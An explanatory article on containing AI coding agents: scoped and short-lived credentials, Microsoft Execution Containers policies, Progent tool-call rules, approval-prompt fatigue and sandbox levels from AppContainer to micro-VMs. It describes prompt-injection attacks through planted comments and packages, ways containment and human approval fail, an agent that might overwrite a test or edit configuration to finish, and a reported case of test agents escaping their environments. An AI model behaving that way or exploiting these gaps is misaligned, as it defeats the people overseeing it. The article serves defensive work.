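Token exchange makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and lifetimes, but leave the policy to whoever runs the server. A careless policy could give the search agent a token that lasts longer than the coding agent's. The standard also requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents in the chain are listed for information, so the repository host should not refuse the search agent merely because a suspect agent started it.

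Cancelling a token is another weak point, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the developer cancels the coding agent's token at 10:06, the search agent's token still works until 10:10, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. A token with a lifetime of a week could keep working for up to a week after the cancellation.

These protections fail if the coding agent copies its token to the search agent. The search agent can then propose changes, and the repository host records them as the coding agent's. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so the host cannot detect the copy. Static API keys are worse. NIST notes that they do not prove identity, give broad access and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

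Even a proper exchange can involve some copying. In the standard's own example, a service briefly holds its caller's token before trading it for a new one. It is safer for the coding agent's harness to make the exchange itself and pass on only the narrower token. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key. DPoP offers less protection against a malicious package running inside the harness, because the package may be able to use the key without copying it.

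### What the standards settle and what is still a draft

A company could build most of this now, because OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE are established, and MCP uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. The standards lack an agreed way for different companies' products to describe a chain of agents.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications supply the components for delegation but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that there are no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over successive token exchanges, and propose six ways to do this. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) deals with limiting what each further agent in the chain may do.

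These three documents are Internet-Drafts, working proposals that lapse within six months unless someone renews them. These versions expire between 1 November and 17 December 2026. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), proposed that the request for a user's consent identify the particular agent asking for access. It expired in February 2026.

NIST is at an even earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked for information on securing AI agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad agreement in the replies that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the companies that replied, such as Okta, sell identity services and stand to gain from that view. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, replied more cautiously,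 warning that people and agents expect finer-grained results from identity systems than current deployments can deliver.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible NIST demonstration project, with software development among the candidate uses. The paper consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, how to bind an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

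By mid-November NIST had published a summary of the comments, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still said the project was soliciting comments and had no draft project description. The page now calls AI agents "SI agents", for super intelligence. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, although such frameworks often influence regulators and government purchasing.

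The most direct official advice came in May, in guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with international partners. According to CyberScoop, the guidance recommends that every agent have a cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials, and that a person approve high-impact actions.

Booth and colleagues' project covers agents inside an organisation but not agents from untrusted outside sources. Individuals are harder to help. If someone gives an agent their personal password, the service has little chance of noticing that an agent is logging in, and NIST says that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

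### Credentials for the date repair

If the repair runs on a remote machine, the credentials could look like this. The lifetimes are illustrative but in the same range as the examples in the token exchange standard, which run from one minute to an hour.

| Credential | What it permits | Who holds it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identity | Work on one copy of the repository | The operating system attaches it to the agent's processes | Until the repair ends |
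| Model token | Requests to one model, up to a spending limit | The harness, outside the environment that runs the tests | One hour |
| Repository read token | Reading the invoicing repository | The program that makes the copy | Five minutes |
| Registry token, if the registry is private | Downloading packages, but not publishing them | The package installer | Fifteen minutes |
| Proposal token | Adding one proposal, without approving or merging it | The harness, once the tests have finished | Five minutes |

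The developer already has a copy of the code on the laptop, so the agent doesn't need the read token. Some repository hosts may not offer a permission limited to a single proposal. In that case, a small service outside the agent's environment can hold the broader token and submit the proposal for the agent.

Giving an agent a separate identity creates a new problem for code review. Many companies require someone other than the author to approve a change. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it may count as someone else and approve the change without another person reviewing it. The review rule should treat the developer and the agent as one party.

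The company with 10,000 repairs should issue these credentials separately for each repair. A shared service account would be easier to set up, but the repository host could not tell the agents apart, and cancelling the account to stop one agent would stop them all.

A bad arrangement is often easy to spot. The repository's history shows only the developer's name, or the only way to stop the agent is to change the developer's password. Keys are stored in configuration files, two agents use the same token, or an agent asks for a password partway through a task. MCP lets agents request extra information from the user but warns against using this for sensitive data. An operator can also try a token from a finished repair on another computer the next day. If the repository host accepts it, the token lasts too long and works for anyone who finds it.

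## Deciding what an agent may access and when it must ask

Short-lived credentials limit what the coding agent can do at the repository host and the package registry. Somebody also has to decide which files, programs and network addresses the agent may use on the machine where it works, and which actions need a person's approval. A policy records those decisions in a format that software outside the agent can enforce.

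### A policy file for the date repair

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) put such a policy into practice. Microsoft previewed them in June 2026 and, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, made them generally available on 7 October. A developer lists the files and network destinations a piece of software needs in JSON, a text format for structured data. MXC translates the list into settings for the chosen type of container, and the operating system enforces them. Microsoft stresses in its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that the policy stays outside the agent's control, so neither the agent nor the code it generates can add permissions.

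The announcement gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent needs to change the site's repository and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it should not edit that configuration. Without an enforced limit, it might break the site by editing the configuration because that looks like the quickest way to finish.

For the date repair, a policy in plain words could be:

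- The agent may read and change the invoicing repository, apart from two things it may only read. These are the file with the failing test and the scripts that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically.
- It may read the programming language's own files and the installed tools, and may write to one temporary folder.
- It may connect to the package registry.
- Windows refuses everything else, including the rest of the home directory, the browser profile, login keys, the company's internal network and all other internet addresses.

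The harness stays outside the container. It contacts the model and submits the finished change, so the container needs no connection for either.

These limits apply to every process in the container, so the model could not use the shell to overwrite the test after the file tool had blocked the change. If the model ran the stranger's setup script, there would be no keys for it to steal.

However, Windows does not apply MXC to every agent automatically. Clubic notes that the protection depends on whether a product has integrated MXC and which tasks it isolates. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex already support it, and Microsoft expects Claude Code to follow. A product can isolate the whole agent or only the code the model generates. If it isolates only shell commands, the agent's built-in file tool keeps whatever access the harness has.

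During the preview, Microsoft warned that its software sometimes generated overly permissive policies, a problem it planned to fix before wider release. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft also advised against treating MXC profiles as security boundaries yet. The code is open source, so outsiders can at least check it. Security researchers at Origin examined the preview and described how one JSON policy model feeds ten containment mechanisms. The same file may therefore give stronger protection on one system than on another.

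### Finding out what the agent needs

A tight policy is hard to write on the first attempt. The date test might need a time-zone database in a system folder that the developer has never opened, and the repair would stop when Windows denied access to it.

MXC has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records the refusals in a JSON report. Permissive mode allows these operations but records them, although other Windows protections still apply.

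Starting in permissive mode makes sense, on a machine that holds nothing valuable. A blocked program often stops at the first missing file, so learning mode may reveal the agent's needs one at a time, whereas a permissive run can reveal most of them at once. The developer can then add rules for the entries with a clear explanation and switch to learning mode for the next several repairs. The policy is ready for enforcement when legitimate repairs no longer cause refusals.

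The developer should not copy the whole report into the policy, because the report records what the agent did, which may be more than the repair required. If the agent followed the stranger's comment during the permissive run, the report would list the setup script's files and addresses, and a policy copied from it would allow the attack.

Clubic adds that these reports are available only for process containers on Windows, the lightest of MXC's container types. Developers who use another type, or work on a Mac, have to find the missing permissions another way.

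IlSoftware.it suggests a simple check of the finished policy. The developer asks the agent to create a file in the project folder, then to open a harmless test file outside it. The second request should fail. The developer should also confirm that Windows blocked the access, because the model may have refused to try, which would not test the policy.

### Files and addresses, or tool calls

Rules about files and network addresses suit an agent that works through ordinary programs. They apply to the tests and package installers it runs, and to anything those programs start, however the model words its command.

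Operating system controls are much less useful for remote services. Suppose the agent looks up the date fault in the company's bug tracker through an MCP connector. Reading one bug and deleting the whole project both send encrypted messages to the same address, so the operating system can only allow or block that address. A rule about tool calls can distinguish the two actions because it applies to the tool's name and the arguments the agent supplies. It could allow the tool that reads a bug, allow comments on this bug only, and block the tool that deletes a project.

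Tool-call rules have the opposite weakness with a shell, where one tool can run any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A coding agent therefore needs limits on which files and addresses its shell can reach, and on which tool calls it can make to remote services.

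Companies commonly apply tool-call rules through a registry and a gateway. An MCP registry is a catalogue of connectors that an administrator can use as a list of approved ones, so that the coding agent finds the official bug-tracker connector rather than one a stranger published under a similar name. Approving a connector doesn't limit how an agent uses it, though. The connector's maker may also add or change tools later, so the administrator should approve a particular version and review updates.

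An MCP gateway is a server between the agents and their connectors. The harness is given only the gateway's address, and the gateway forwards the calls its rules allow. It can leave dangerous tools out of the list it sends to the model, check arguments, log calls and keep credentials, such as those for a bug tracker, away from the agent.

Like any layer above the kernel, a gateway fails if the agent can reach the bug tracker another way. The file-and-address policy can prevent this by allowing connections to the gateway and blocking the bug tracker's own address. Tools built into the harness also bypass the gateway. This matters a great deal for coding agents, whose file and shell tools are usually built in.

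### Progent and rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy language for tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet stated conditions. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as ending the run, asking the user, or sending the agent an error message so that it tries another way. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

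A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before it reads anything an attacker could have planted. It can then propose changes as the task proceeds. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A policy change needs no approval if the new policy still blocks every call that the old one blocked. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval from a person or under a predefined rule. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies.

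In the date repair, the initial policy might allow the agent to read the repository and run the failing test. The error message then identifies the date file, and the policy model proposes permission to edit it, which needs approval because it expands the agent's access. A proposal to restrict reading to the folder with the date code would take effect at once. If the stranger's comment misled the policy model into proposing permission for the setup script, the solver would flag that as an expansion too. The approver would have to judge whether the expansion is useful or harmful, because the solver cannot determine this.

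Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and plants attackers' instructions in the data that tools return. ASB has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies.

| Benchmark | Policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Written by the model at the start, with no updates | 2.5% |
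| AgentDojo | Written and updated by the model, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Written and updated by the model, with human review | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Written and updated by the model, with every expansion approved | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by people | 0% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the model's policies as without Progent. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo expanded an agent's permissions, so a human approver would see few requests.

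Approving every expansion is meant to represent a careless user, and the 1.0% result under that condition is impressive. But the solver's check cannot have contributed to it, because the approver accepted everything the solver flagged. The improvement must have come from blocking calls by default and from a policy model that mostly resisted the planted instructions. Refusing every expansion gave better security, as the design predicts, but some tasks legitimately need an expansion.

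Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. AgentDojo includes no shell-based repair tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how well Progent would protect a coding agent. Progent can also run as a proxy, much like an MCP gateway, but then it does not cover built-in tools.

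The later paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand, which they often fail to do. It also objects that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. The second objection seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since updates that loosen the rules now require approval by default. It still applies to anyone who approves all such updates automatically, as in the main tests.

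### What an approval prompt costs

The traditional alternative to a detailed policy is to ask the user. Suppose a longer repair takes 100 actions, and the developer spends ten seconds on each prompt:

$$100 \times 10 \text{ seconds} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}.$$

The interruptions are scattered through the task, so the developer can't do much else in the meantime. At the same rate, 10,000 repairs would take about 2,800 hours of attention.

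People do not keep up that level of attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

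Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The second half of the 100-action repair would fall in the range of 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real repository and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. Even so, the 13.6% refusal rate would have to rise a lot before routine prompts were a dependable safeguard.

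A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because actions that stay inside it no longer need approval. If 80 of the 100 actions stayed inside, the remaining 20 prompts would take just over three minutes. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

Anthropic prefers auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. After the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

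In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed. A person who reviewed everything the classifier let through would therefore have caught few of the dangerous commands it missed, if they were only as attentive as the testers. They might do better with far fewer prompts to read.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people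 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Approval prompts work better when they are fewer and each presents a real decision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. For the date repair, the developer could approve the plan and review the finished change, with a separate prompt before the agent adds a new package. The policy would govern everything in between, because approving a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it.

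### Permitted access and its purpose

A rule can specify which files, addresses and tool calls an agent may use, but not what the agent will use them for. The date-repair policy allows access to the source code and the package registry, both of which the agent needs. Some registries accept uploads at the same address as downloads, so a malicious package that carried its author's upload key could publish the invoicing code there without breaking a rule.

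More detailed rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a policy allows Slack messages only to a user called Alice but doesn't restrict their text. According to IlSoftware.it, one question MXC leaves open is how to protect data that an agent may legitimately read.

Anthropic's classifier is meant to take context into account, for instance by checking whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code there. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. However, because the classifier uses a model to judge an action's purpose, its decisions are less certain than those of a rule based on the address.

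An operator can often avoid the judgement by separating the steps. For the date repair, the agent could download packages in a container that holds no source code, then run the tests in one that has the code but no network connection. Neither container would have both the code and a way to send it out.

### Who should write the policy

As is usual in computer security, people write MXC's rules and software enforces them. A fixed policy is easy to review and test, and nothing the agent reads can change it. Companies can also set a policy that overrides the developer's. Clubic reported in October that administrators would soon be able to use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, to restrict process containers regardless of what the developer had permitted. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, published during Ignite in November 2026, describes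 controls for finding supported agents and setting their boundaries. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) covers the MXC policies.

Shi and colleagues argue that no fixed policy suits an agent whose tasks vary, because a policy broad enough for every task is too loose to block attacks. Writing a new policy by hand for each request would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so they have a model write each policy.

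Their results support both sides. The model's policies stopped nearly all the attacks without anybody writing rules for each task, but human review or human rules stopped the rest. Reviewers in an experiment may also be more careful than a developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon. The two sides disagree largely about whether, in practice, a model is more likely to write a bad rule than a person is to write an overly broad one to save time. Anthropic's figures on standing permissions suggest that people very often write overly broad rules.

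Progent can combine a fixed policy written by the organisation with the model's policy, which decides only the calls that the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids. The model therefore cannot allow a call that the organisation has forbidden. It also cannot restrict calls that the organisation has explicitly allowed, so the fixed policy should contain few blanket permissions.

A fixed policy is enough for the date repair because the 10,000 repairs are similar. The company could use one template and fill in the name of each repository. Generated rules are more useful for a general assistant that books travel in the morning and reconciles invoices in the afternoon, provided that a fixed policy limits how far those rules can expand.

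The signs that a policy is too strict usually appear quickly. The agent stalls or keeps requesting the same file, and the learning-mode report fills with refusals of requests that had innocent explanations. If nobody corrects the policy, users start to avoid it. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

A policy that is too loose causes no errors, so somebody has to look for it. Typical signs are permissions that no repair has used for weeks, rules that allow a whole interpreter or home directory, and approvals that users have made permanent with "don't ask again". The operator can remove an unused permission and run a few repairs in learning mode. If the repairs finish without a refusal, the agent probably did not need the permission.

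## Containing the code an agent runs

The policy for the date repair allows access to one repository, a temporary folder and one package registry. Something still has to keep the test, and every program it starts, within those limits. The kernel can restrict an ordinary process on the laptop, or the operator can run the code on a simulated computer or on a real one elsewhere. The policy can stay nearly the same in each case, but the confined code shares more with its host, the machine it runs on, in some cases than in others. A flaw in anything shared may let the code out.

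| Level | What the code shares with the host | What the boundary depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and parts of the user's session | The kernel's checks and correct rules | The work of writing the rules |
| Separate login session | The kernel and the installed programs | Separation between accounts and sessions | Another account and session to manage |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel's separate views of files, processes and network | An image to build and keep updated |
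| Container with an intercepting kernel | A narrower part of the host's kernel | The intercepting kernel, then the host's | Slower file access and system calls |
| Micro-VM | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | That software, the processor and the host's configuration | Start-up time, and memory for a second kernel |
| Separate cloud machine | Nothing on the user's computer | The cloud provider, and the connections the operator adds | Rent, network delay and less confidentiality |

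### Restricted processes and login sessions

The lightest option leaves the test on the laptop as an ordinary process and has the kernel apply extra rules to it.

On Windows this mechanism is AppContainer, which Microsoft originally built for apps from its store. The process gets its own identity as well as the developer's, and Windows lets it open a file only if the file's permissions allow both. The permissions on the developer's login keys allow the developer but not the AppContainer, so the test can't read the keys.

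On a Mac, the harness can run the test under Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The harness supplies a profile of allowed operations, and the kernel enforces it on the test and its child processes. Apple has deprecated the command that loads these profiles, but it still works and several coding agents rely on it.

On Linux, Bubblewrap gives the process a private view of the file system that contains only the folders the operator lists, so a program that looks for login keys outside those folders won't find them. Bubblewrap can also remove network access and filter system calls.

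None of these mechanisms starts a second kernel, so a restricted process needs little more time or memory than an unrestricted one. However, the test still sends its system calls to the kernel that protects the rest of the laptop, so a flaw in how that kernel handles any permitted call could defeat the sandbox. Mistakes in the rules are probably more common, since a single rule that allows access to too broad a folder can expose private files.

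According to Microsoft, running an agent in a separate Windows login session keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, which makes it harder for the agent to show the user a fake window or type into the user's apps. Each session also runs under its own account, which gives the agent a separate identity.

A session can expose more files than a restricted process, because its ordinary account can open any file that the machine makes available to everyone, while an AppContainer starts with access to very little. Microsoft intends sessions for agents that operate a desktop or keep many processes running for a long time. The date repair needs neither, so it can run in a tightly restricted process, which would protect the developer's files better than a session without additional file rules.

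### Containers and the shared kernel

A container starts from an image, a stored set of files that includes the programming language, libraries and tools the test needs. The company could start all 10,000 repairs from a few such images and know that each repair has the same software versions.

On Linux, a container is not much stronger than a Bubblewrap sandbox, because both rely on the same features of the host's kernel. Container software mainly adds images, network management and limits on processor and memory use. These help run repairs at scale but do little against code that exploits a kernel flaw.

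gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces the container's contact with the host's kernel. It places a second kernel, which is an ordinary program, between the two. When the test opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it with its own implementation, making only a limited set of calls to the host. Hostile code would normally have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

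gVisor's interception makes each system call slower. A test that mostly does arithmetic on dates would hardly be affected, but installing packages can involve thousands of small files and may take noticeably longer. Some programs also need Linux features that gVisor lacks. An operator should therefore time a complete repair, including the installation step, before adopting gVisor.

Windows has its own version of Linux containers, provided through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux software on a Windows machine. Pogorelec (2026), in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, reported their release at the end of September. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that Windows creates a Linux virtual machine for each container session. Containers in the same session therefore share that virtual machine's kernel, not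 the Windows kernel, so repairs that must not affect one another need separate sessions.

Companies can use Intune to turn WSL containers off or restrict where they download images from. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* adds that Microsoft's Defender security software can record what happens inside the containers. It also describes a new network design that sends container traffic through processes in the user's Windows context, meant to improve compatibility with company networks and VPNs (encrypted connections into them). This design might also let a malicious package reach the same internal servers as the developer, unless the policy blocks that access.

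### Micro-VMs and separate machines

Software called a hypervisor runs each virtual machine on the host. A conventional virtual machine imitates many devices and starts a complete operating system, which takes time. A micro-VM leaves out most of this so that it starts quickly.

Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, is the best-known system for running micro-VMs. A small process on the host creates each micro-VM from a kernel and a disk image and simulates the few devices it needs. When code in the micro-VM makes a system call, the micro-VM's own kernel handles it. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine and would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach the host.

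A Firecracker micro-VM is a considerably stronger boundary than a container, but Firecracker's documentation warns that its overall security depends on a well-configured Linux host. AWS already uses Firecracker for production workloads, which is good evidence that the design can work at scale, but a company that installs it on a poorly maintained server won't get the same protection. The host must also support hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not offer.

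Ordinary software can be hard to run in a micro-VM that uses an unusual operating system. One of MXC's two micro-VM options uses Nanvix, a small operating system from Microsoft Research. Microsoft says Nanvix supports more than 150 standard Unix system calls and can run Python, JavaScript and Rust programs unchanged. Its designers built it for short-lived cloud functions, not long-running processes. It could probably run the date test, but a repository whose tests start a database might need a micro-VM with ordinary Linux.

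An operator can also put only the tools in the micro-VM. According to Microsoft's *security overview*, Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies manage their cloud systems, runs its tools in an isolated micro-VM, separate from the part of the agent that works with the model. The date repair uses the same division, with the harness outside the container.

Running an agent on a separate cloud machine keeps its code off the user's computer. In Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, for example, an agent works on a company-managed cloud PC, which Microsoft describes as disposable if an attacker compromises it. Such machines are usually virtual machines too, so the provider relies on a hypervisor to separate its customers. The operator can still use a restricted process or a container inside the cloud machine, and Microsoft plans to add MXC for this.

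### One MXC policy at several levels

MXC lets a developer choose among most of these levels without writing a new policy for each.

| MXC option | Where it runs | What enforces the policy | Status after the October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Windows 11 | AppContainer | Generally available |
| Process container | macOS | Seatbelt | Generally available |
| Process container | Linux | Bubblewrap by default | Generally available |
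| Session container | Windows 11 | A separate account and session | Generally available |
| WSL container | Windows 11 | A Linux container inside a virtual machine | Generally available |
| Micro-VM | Windows and Linux | Nanvix or Hyperlight, with hardware virtualisation | Experimental |

Microsoft's post of 7 October, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, announces that MXC as a whole is generally available. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* and IlSoftware.it both describe four container types and label only the micro-VM experimental. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists the other three as the release's isolation layers.

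Some of these options matured quickly. Microsoft's project documentation for the June preview still listed session containers, WSL containers and the Seatbelt option as experimental. Windows machines need recent updates. According to IlSoftware.it, process containers on Windows 11 24H2 require at least build 26100.9278 and session containers at least build 26100.9550, so a computer may support process containers but not session containers.

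The same policy can have different effects on different operating systems. The developer dsebastien reports in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* that MXC's macOS option rejects network rules that name a website, an address or a port. The policy for the date repair allows connections only to the package registry, so a developer on a Mac can't use that rule directly. MXC's documentation suggests letting the sandbox connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections to a list of permitted sites. A package installer that ignores the proxy can't connect, which is inconvenient but doesn't bypass the policy.

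The limitation seems to come from MXC more than from macOS. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox uses the same macOS features but supports lists of permitted domains.

The release is also weaker evidence of security than the label "generally available" suggests. The day before the release, Microsoft removed its preview warning about treating MXC profiles as security boundaries, but dsebastien found that no isolation mechanism had changed at the same time. He still recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

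Programmers on Hacker News, a technology forum, also criticised the size of MXC's code, which one of them put at about 350,000 lines. Another replied that at least half was comments and tests. A large codebase is not evidence of a particular flaw, and the operating system does most of the enforcement. The translation of the policy into each system's settings is newer and less proven, and a mistake there could leave a folder open even if AppContainer works correctly. Origin's examination of the preview did not test whether the isolation holds.

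MXC's process containers are a sensible choice for the date repair on a laptop, where the main risks are a mistaken command and an ordinary malicious package. They should not be the only barrier between an unknown attacker's code and a company's production servers.

### OpenShell and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

MXC is a library that developers build into their own products. Nvidia's OpenShell is a runtime for agents that need to run for long periods. On Windows, OpenShell uses MXC, and Microsoft presents the combination as an easy way to deploy autonomous, always-on agents safely. OpenShell therefore leaves operators with less integration work, but the containment it gets from MXC is no stronger than the type of container it uses.

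The two products overlap. One developer who builds on OpenShell asked on Hacker News why every company ships its own sandbox runtime instead of agreeing on a common policy model. Another replied that MXC was designed to support several operating systems and that OpenShell doesn't meet this requirement. Without a shared model, an operator who changes products may have to rewrite the policy and test it again.

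The company with 10,000 repairs has to manage sandboxes across a cluster, and it may already use Kubernetes for its other software. Kubernetes works best when pods are interchangeable. If one copy of a web server fails, Kubernetes starts another and sends the traffic there. A pod with a half-finished repair is not interchangeable with a new one, because it contains edited files and installed packages that the new one would lack.

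Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is an open-source extension for this kind of work. It adds an object type that represents one long-lived environment with a stable name and its own storage. The operator defines a template, and each repair gets a sandbox made from it. Kubernetes can keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that a new repair doesn't have to wait for one to start.

Agent Sandbox organises these environments but does not supply the isolation, which depends on the runtime the operator chooses for each pod. Operators usually choose an ordinary container runtime. They can instead use gVisor, or they can use Kata Containers, which puts each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. An operator who sees the word "sandbox" throughout the configuration could easily miss that thousands of repairs are still running in ordinary containers.

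### Start-up time, memory and density

A harness can reuse one sandbox for a whole repair or start a fresh one for every tool call. Fresh sandboxes prevent one command from leaving a hidden background process for the next, but each takes time to start. If $n$ is the number of calls and $t$ is the start-up time, the added delay is $nt$ when the calls run one after another. For a task with 50 calls:

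$$50 \times 20 \text{ ms} = 1 \text{ second}$$

$$50 \times 125 \text{ ms} = 6.25 \text{ seconds}$$

The first figure uses the fastest start-up time reported by the openEuler project, whose Linux distribution began at Huawei. The second uses the start-up time AWS has long given for Firecracker. Either delay is small compared with the several minutes that the 50 model responses may take in total.

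Published start-up times measure different things, however, and nearly all come from the developers of the systems concerned.

| System | Reported start-up | Reported memory or density | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| openEuler sandboxes | As low as 20 ms | 100,000 launched within 10 seconds | openEuler's own report |
| MXC with Nanvix | About 100 ms until the code starts | About 100 MB each | Microsoft's documentation, as dsebastien reports it |
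| Firecracker | About 125 ms | Under 5 MB each, not counting the memory assigned to the machine | AWS's own figures |
| mvm, a tool that uses Firecracker | About 10 seconds, or 0.5 seconds from a ready pool | Not given | mvm's developers |
| Azure Container Apps sessions | Milliseconds from a ready pool | Hundreds or thousands at once | Microsoft |

These figures can't be used for a ranking. Firecracker's 125 milliseconds and mvm's 10 seconds probably differ so much because mvm's figure covers the start of a complete, usable Linux system. If the harness waited 10 seconds before each of 50 calls, the repair would take more than eight minutes longer. A ready pool would cut the added delay to 25 seconds.

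The test may also need more time after the sandbox has started. The engineer amitlimaye1, in *Warm Pools*, puts Python's start-up time at about 200 milliseconds, which is longer than Firecracker's own delay and would add 10 seconds over 50 calls. A snapshot avoids much of this work. The operator starts Python once, saves the machine's memory, and restores copies for later calls.

Snapshots can also save memory. mohakchugh illustrates this with a function that has 512 MB of memory but touches only 20 MB in a typical run. The restored machine reads those 20 MB from the snapshot and leaves the rest on disk. Using less memory per sandbox increases density, the number of sandboxes that fit on one server. Ten Nanvix sandboxes, at 100 MB each, would use a gigabyte before any additional memory for the tests. In a large fleet, total memory use affects which servers a company has to buy.

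The speed of MXC's Nanvix option also depends on a snapshot, which dsebastien says exists only on Windows. On Linux the machine boots from scratch every time, so the 100 milliseconds measured on a developer's laptop may not apply to a Linux cluster.

However, a snapshot copies everything in the machine's memory. If the operator takes it after loading a repository token, every machine restored from it has that token. The snapshot can also copy the random number generator's state, so two restored machines might create the same secret key unless the software refreshes this state. Operators should take snapshots before loading any credentials and destroy used sandboxes instead of returning them to the pool.

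openEuler's figure of 100,000 launches in ten seconds is an average of 10,000 per second, enough to start a sandbox for every repair in the fleet within a second. A buyer would need to know how many servers shared the work, and whether each sandbox could already run a test, before comparing this with any other system.

For the date repair, one sandbox for the whole task is usually better than 50 fresh ones, because the packages stay installed and the agent can inspect temporary files left by the failed test. A fresh sandbox is most useful when the level of trust changes. For instance, the harness could install packages and run the tests in one sandbox, then check the final change in another that contains only the repository and known copies of the packages.

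### Choosing by the harm a failure could do

The right level of isolation depends on what hostile code could reach if it escaped its sandbox. A container may be adequate on an empty, disposable machine, because an attacker who reaches the host finds nothing to steal. The same container is a much greater risk on a laptop that holds keys to the company's production servers.

In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories reached systems outside their test environments. Operators should therefore not rely on an agent's good behaviour to help contain it, even if they trust every file it reads. Microsoft cites models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding micro-VMs.

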